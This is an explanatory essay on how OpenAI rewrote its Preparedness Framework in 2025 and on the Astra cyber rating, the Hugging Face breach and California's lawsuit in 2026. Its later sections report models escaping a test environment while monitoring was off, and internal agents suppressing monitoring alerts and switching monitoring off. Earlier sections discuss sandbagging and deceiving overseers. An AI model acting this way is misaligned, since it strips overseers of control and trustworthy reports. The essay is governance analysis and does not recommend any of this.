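OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, on April 15, 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1 and the day before it released o3. The first version had lasted almost sixteen months. In the second, OpenAI withdrew several promises, including the one to test models fine-tuned for misuse, and made a few new ones. Later releases have to be judged by the new version, under which some checks that OpenAI promised in 2023 are optional.

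OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) opens with the company's reasons for the rewrite. OpenAI wrote that its models had so far been safe to release in the areas it tracked because they were not capable enough to cause severe harm. It expected that to change soon, so it needed to plan safeguards as well as measure abilities. It was also releasing better models more often and wanted tests that could keep pace.

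Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the changes split AI safety experts. Several praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily and liked its clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was happy overall to see an update but wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

| Clause | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
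|---|---|---|---|
| Categories tracked | Cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement; five "research categories" with lighter duties | Mostly loosens |
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical | Clarifies, but tells outsiders less |
| Release rule | Medium or below, with safeguards on | A high model may go out if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Mostly clarifies |
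| When to test | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Loosens for training, tightens for agents used internally |
| Fine-tuned testing | Part of the standard evaluation | Depends on the access users will have | Loosens |
| Automated tests | No rule | Compulsory for every covered model; human-led tests are optional | Clarifies, but allows less human testing |
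| Outside review | Independent audits | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Loosens |
| Publication | Inside the company | Results for major releases | Tightens |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee; the board may reverse | The same, with a committee of directors overseeing | Mostly unchanged |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | OpenAI "deprioritized" them | Loosens |

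### Categories and thresholds

OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". A risk is "net new" if nobody could have caused the harm in the same way with the tools of 2021. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition only clarifies the 2023 text, which referred to "many individuals".

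OpenAI applied the criteria and moved several dangers from the tracked list to research categories. It split the old autonomy category, continuing to track self-improvement but no longer tracking a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, which ARC had tested in GPT-4. Nuclear and radiological weapons also became a research category. OpenAI promises to study the threats in these categories and develop better tests for them, but reaching a dangerous level in one does not by itself block a model's release.

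OpenAI argued that much of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. The scarcity of material is a good reason to think a chatbot would add little, but the secrecy only explains why OpenAI cannot measure the danger well.

Two of the research categories, sandbagging and "undermining safeguards", were an improvement. The latter includes deceiving overseers and sabotaging the code meant to contain the model. The 2023 framework had placed deception tests under persuasion. If a model is rated high in a tracked category and can also undermine safeguards, OpenAI now has to show that its protections would still work.

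OpenAI loosened some thresholds and tightened others. In 2023, a model was rated high in CBRN if it enabled an expert to develop any new kind of threat. OpenAI had explained that even a weak new threat was a warning of catastrophic ones to come. In 2025 it removed this criterion, and with it the early warning, keeping only a critical threshold for "highly dangerous" new threats. But it also tightened the biology test by comparing the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. Otherwise, each new model could look harmless because an earlier chatbot already gave similar help.

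The April 2025 rewrite raised the threshold for the critical level in self-improvement and lowered it in cybersecurity. Under the 2023 text, a model could have reached the critical level in self-improvement by finding, on its own, a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 text requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In cybersecurity, the 2023 text required working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model would ever have achieved. The 2025 text refers instead to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and an OpenAI model reached that level in 2026.

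### Two grades instead of four

OpenAI removed the low and medium grades because they were "not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This was a fair reason, since models with either grade were released under the same rule. But outsiders lost useful information. When OpenAI rated deep research medium for cybersecurity in February 2025, its first medium rating in that category, readers learned that the risk had grown. Under the new rules, they would have learned only that the risk was not yet high.

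The April 2025 rewrite changed OpenAI's release limit less than Goldman and Kahn's report suggests. They reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing high-risk models, whereas previously it had ruled out anything above medium. But the 2023 limit applied to a model's grade with safeguards on, so OpenAI could already release a dangerous model if safeguards brought its grade down to medium. The 2025 grade is based only on what the model can do, and OpenAI assesses the safeguards separately.

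The 2025 framework has a better method for evaluating safeguards. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, an approach it now called "flawed". A model that refuses every question about viruses would score poorly on such a test and so look safe, even if a simple jailbreak made it answer. Under the new framework, OpenAI must identify the ways severe harm could occur, match each with safeguards, and report how well those safeguards work.

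However, OpenAI did not define "sufficiently minimize", whereas the 2023 rule had at least named a grade that the model had to reach. In ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman thought the new version "clearly better" and more sensibly organised. He particularly welcomed its attention to models that act against their developers' wishes inside the company, a risk the 2023 text had covered in one sentence. But he found the safeguards against such models inadequate. He concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hardly specified how sure it had to be that any safeguard worked.

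### When and how OpenAI tests

The 2025 framework ties testing to deployment, whereas the 2023 version tied it to training. OpenAI tests a checkpoint during development only if the company forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. This loosens the rule, because a forecast is least useful when a model turns out to be better than expected, as METR found o3 to be.

The scope widened in other respects to include major agents that OpenAI uses only internally and changes to an existing model's availability, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. If a model is below the high threshold, fine-tuned or compressed versions of it normally need no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe they are significantly more capable.

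The change to fine-tuned testing is the clearest retreat. The 2023 text promised tests on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". Under the 2025 text, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, using the model's most powerful settings and the best available tools. It adjusts the method to the access that users will have, and gives fine-tuning "if the weights will be released" as an example. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can retrain it.)

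One reasonable argument for this is that a criminal who can only type questions into ChatGPT cannot retrain the model, so tests of a fine-tuned version might overstate what that person could do. The argument fails if someone steals the weights. OpenAI takes theft seriously, so the framework requires strong security for models rated High.

OpenAI did not announce that it had withdrawn the promise. In the relevant entry in its list of changes, it said it was offering "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities. Readers would have had to compare the two documents to notice the removal, which supports Adler's use of the word "quietly".

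The 2025 framework also requires every covered model to take a set of automated tests, called "scalable evaluations", for which OpenAI sets a warning score in advance. If the model stays below that score, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by human experts or a laboratory study. The framework therefore allows OpenAI to release a new model without any human having tried to make it do something dangerous.

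The 2023 text had not required human tests either, but its sample scorecard included an example of one. Trained biologists would try to write instructions for producing a dangerous agent, some with only a search engine and others with the model as well. Such a study measures how much the model helps a real person, which an automated quiz can only estimate. But it takes weeks, and OpenAI wanted evaluations that suited more frequent releases.

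### Outside review, publication and the final decision

In 2023, OpenAI promised independent audits of its evaluations and safeguards, with auditors either reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. In 2025, it promised to work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It attached similar conditions to outside tests of its safeguards. Only the security of High-capability models still gets regular outside audits. The list of changes doesn't mention this change either.

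The rewritten framework has a much stronger rule on publication. OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each tracked category and its reasons for going ahead with each major deployment. It must also describe the safeguards for any model above the high threshold. It may redact or summarise to protect safety or its intellectual property. Until then, OpenAI had promised public reports in joint commitments with other companies, at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

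How far this helps depends on which deployments count as major. OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to publish its findings "with each frontier model release" and cited deep research as a case where it had done so, although that report had come 23 days late. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models. GPT-4.1, released a day before the updated framework, was an obvious example.

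The chief executive still makes the final decision and can still do so without the Safety Advisory Group. The board of directors can still reverse it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee now has a defined role in overseeing decisions. But the 2025 text drops two small protections from the 2023 version, under which directors were to receive the relevant documents "without needing to proactively ask" and the leadership was to consult them when choosing the advisory group's members. The new text lets the committee ask for reports and has no provision for consulting directors on appointments.

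Employees gained a formal way to report breaches of the framework, and OpenAI promised to investigate those reports. They may also request a summary of test results and of the group's recommendation. Under the old text, reports and decisions were already supposed to be visible within the company, with redactions.

### Persuasion

GPT-4o's medium grade had come from the persuasion category. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI dropped this category after several recent models had reached medium. Under the old rules, OpenAI could not release a model as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a whole country. It would have had to stop developing a model at the critical level, which meant one that could get almost anyone to act "against their natural interest".

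OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework instead of making it a research category, and said it would handle the subject through other rules. Its Model Spec bars manipulation of political views, its usage policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for influence operations among its customers. OpenAI also said it would keep studying how models affect users' emotional well-being.

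OpenAI's main reason was that persuasion did not meet the criteria for a severe harm. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. The most likely are the requirements that a harm be new and that it be immediate or impossible to repair, since propaganda is old and usually works slowly enough for opponents to respond. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It cited its part in C2PA, a coalition that develops technical standards for recording where media come from, and its support for California and Florida bills on labelling AI content.

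Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded a group that fights manipulated media, called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, objected that the danger depends on who is being persuaded, and that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Bogen said it would be a "troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems got closer to posing them.

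Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a response from society did not excuse OpenAI from making its own. He pointed to the old critical threshold, a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Such a model would be extremely dangerous on any reasonable definition, and the new framework does not mention it. He also asked o3 to assess OpenAI's reasoning. o3's answer called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended at least a research category. This is a weak argument, since a model's answer depends heavily on how someone words the question.

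One safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the change seemed reasonable. He spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment. He said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent risk than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Evidence supports both points. OpenAI had needed thousands of participants to measure how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories. Persuasive models can therefore also do good, and a high persuasion score would not by itself show that a model was harmful.

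But usage rules apply to customers, and OpenAI can enforce them only after an influence campaign has begun. OpenAI can use a test before release to estimate how much influence a campaign could have and decide how closely to watch for one. Restrictions on campaigning are also of little use when the model itself, rather than a campaigner, misleads a lonely or confused user. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research organisation, was more neutral than the other critics. He thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, and that the effect on politics was not yet clear.

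OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update ten days after it removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories. The update is poor evidence against that decision, because the old persuasion tests measured whether people changed their minds on political topics and would probably not have caught a model that praised a user's business ideas.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. In 2025, some members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft of the code made testing for disinformation voluntary. The new framework covers "harmful manipulation", cyber offence, CBRN risks and loss of control, among other areas. OpenAI therefore again has a public document that covers assessing and reducing manipulation risks, but it published the document to meet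 legal requirements and has not restored persuasion to the Preparedness Framework, which governs its own release decisions.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

The other disputed change concerns competition. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". This is a loosening, because the 2023 framework had no such clause.

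Under the full text, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a tracked category only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a model with high or critical capability in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If it lowers its safeguards, it must acknowledge the change publicly, keep them more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

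OpenAI's reasoning is about marginal risk, the extra danger that one more model adds. If a rival releases a model that will help anyone make a known toxin, a terrorist would use that one. Strict safeguards on OpenAI's model would then prevent few attacks, while making it less useful to legitimate chemists. On these assumptions, relaxing the safeguards somewhat would add little danger.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the company was signalling that none of its safety promises was "carved in stone". He believed competitive pressure, not safety, governed its decisions.

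Their fear is justified, although OpenAI included the condition about staying more protective to avoid a race to the bottom. A company can satisfy that condition by being slightly more protective than its most careless competitor. If several companies adopted the same rule, one reckless release could lower the standard for all of them. The marginal argument also weakens as more models become available, because the careless rival might withdraw or repair its model after the others have already relaxed their safeguards.

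OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. Outsiders could check that it had made an announcement but would have to rely on the company's assessment of the overall risk. A rival's conduct can also affect a release in ways the conditions do not cover. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". That could make the group more willing to approve a model, even if no one had formally lowered the requirements or told the public.

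Still, the clause is less drastic than Goldman and Kahn suggested when they wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would still need safeguards after a rival's release. It could also have rewritten the 2023 framework in response to a competitor at any time, without conditions. Under the new text, it at least commits to telling the public.

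### Who ran the preparedness work

OpenAI rewrote these rules while the people responsible for them were changing jobs. The newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of Preparedness, had stepped down about three weeks earlier. He announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare AI team and was writing code again after 11 years. OpenAI had not publicly announced the change. A spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the new framework.

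Candela had held the post since July 2024, when OpenAI moved his predecessor, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, to research on reasoning. OpenAI did not announce that change either. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry's move was particularly alarming because he had at one point been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all". This is one anonymous person's opinion, but it is documented that the leader changed twice in nine months.

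OpenAI did not name another head. The spokesperson said the company had consolidated safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal, a five-year employee, had led for two months. She was in charge of "all of the evaluation calls" about which safeguards were necessary. Other teams shared the preparedness work. The framework does not name the group's other members, so outsiders cannot tell how many also had products to launch.

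Another former employee wrote to Obsolete that safety information was "very siloed" at OpenAI. "I could never really tell what we had promised," this person wrote, or whether the company had done it and who was working on it. If staff could not find that out, some complaints about broken promises may have been wrong, and real breaches may have gone unreported. The new right to report violations is of limited use to staff who do not know what the rules require.

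The structure of OpenAI's Preparedness team was in dispute again in the summer of 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

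The two sides agree that different people lead different subjects, but disagree about whether those people still form a team. OpenAI had described a similar division of the work in April 2025. Even if the Financial Times was right, breaking up the team would not have violated the framework. The 2023 version had given the Preparedness team a long list of duties, including a monthly report to the leadership and the board, but the 2025 version mentions neither the team nor the report.

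### What California's law adds

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Before then, no law written for such frameworks required OpenAI to follow its own. Each framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and ensures its own compliance. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

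SB 53 also requires a public report with each new frontier model and forbids materially false statements about how a company is following its framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law lets each company decide how long to test, whether to fine-tune and which risk level is too high, but makes those decisions binding.

SB 53 gives companies a new reason to keep their commitments vague. A promise to test fine-tuned models is easy to enforce because the company either tested them or did not, but a promise to use outside evaluators "when available and feasible" is very hard to break. OpenAI loosened its commitments before SB 53 existed, so it was not reacting to the law.

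One ambiguity in the 2025 framework is in its cybersecurity section. The section requires strong safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' wishes) before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with high capability. But the accompanying description of the risk refers to a model that also has "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The requirement could be read strictly, as covering every model with high cyber capability, or leniently, as covering only those that can also act alone for long periods. The wording could support either side in a legal dispute between OpenAI and California.

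It is also uncertain which of OpenAI's documents the state can enforce. The company said in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". A separate document, the new Frontier Governance Framework, addresses specific legal duties. OpenAI might argue that SB 53 does not require it to keep promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

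### Astra and another rewrite

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with critical capability and expected to update the document before it had any. By August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited this evidence and the July break-in at Hugging Face as signs of growing risk.

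The same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had paused work on Astra and about two weeks of other training, and put its largest training run on hold. The 2025 rules require a halt when a model reaches the critical level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The framework therefore appears to have influenced a costly decision, though the incident at Hugging Face and the public criticism that followed may have mattered as much.

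The break-in exposed a gap between the framework and OpenAI's practice. In 2025 the company had warned that a model able to escape its test environment or evade monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to control every other risk. It listed AI monitors that watch what agents do as one possible safeguard. Yet Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated it. The list was illustrative, so this omission does not prove that OpenAI breached the framework. OpenAI then made closer monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. The system samples every piece of text a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

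On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was critical, the first of the company's models to receive that grade. OpenAI based the decision on Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which is close to the threshold it rewrote in 2025. The 2023 wording, which referred to all software projects, might have let the company grade Astra only high. The announcement linked to the April 2025 framework, which suggests that OpenAI had not finished the promised update before Astra reached the critical level.

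### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September 2026 and sued the company on November 16 over the July break-in. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing models, so the state is accusing the company of endangering the public through the tests themselves. The 2023 framework concentrated on what a model might do after release, while the 2025 version gives more attention to internal use, where this failure occurred.

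Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing under its public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither that article nor Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments inadequately and deceiving the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also cites an October report by OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, a danger the 2025 framework calls "undermining safeguards".

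OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. His point about the industry is fair, since other companies' models also broke into outside systems that summer, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the incidents it knew of.

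The accusation of deception could make voluntary promises enforceable even without SB 53. If a company tells the public that it follows certain safety practices but does not, a court may find that it misled people, even if no law required them. The state would have to prove what OpenAI said, what it did, and that the difference was misleading. A specific promise would again be easier to enforce than a vague one.

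The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to end the alleged practices, and it wants the company to give up any profits from them. It is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each defendant, those penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but the order and the loss of profits are likely to matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.
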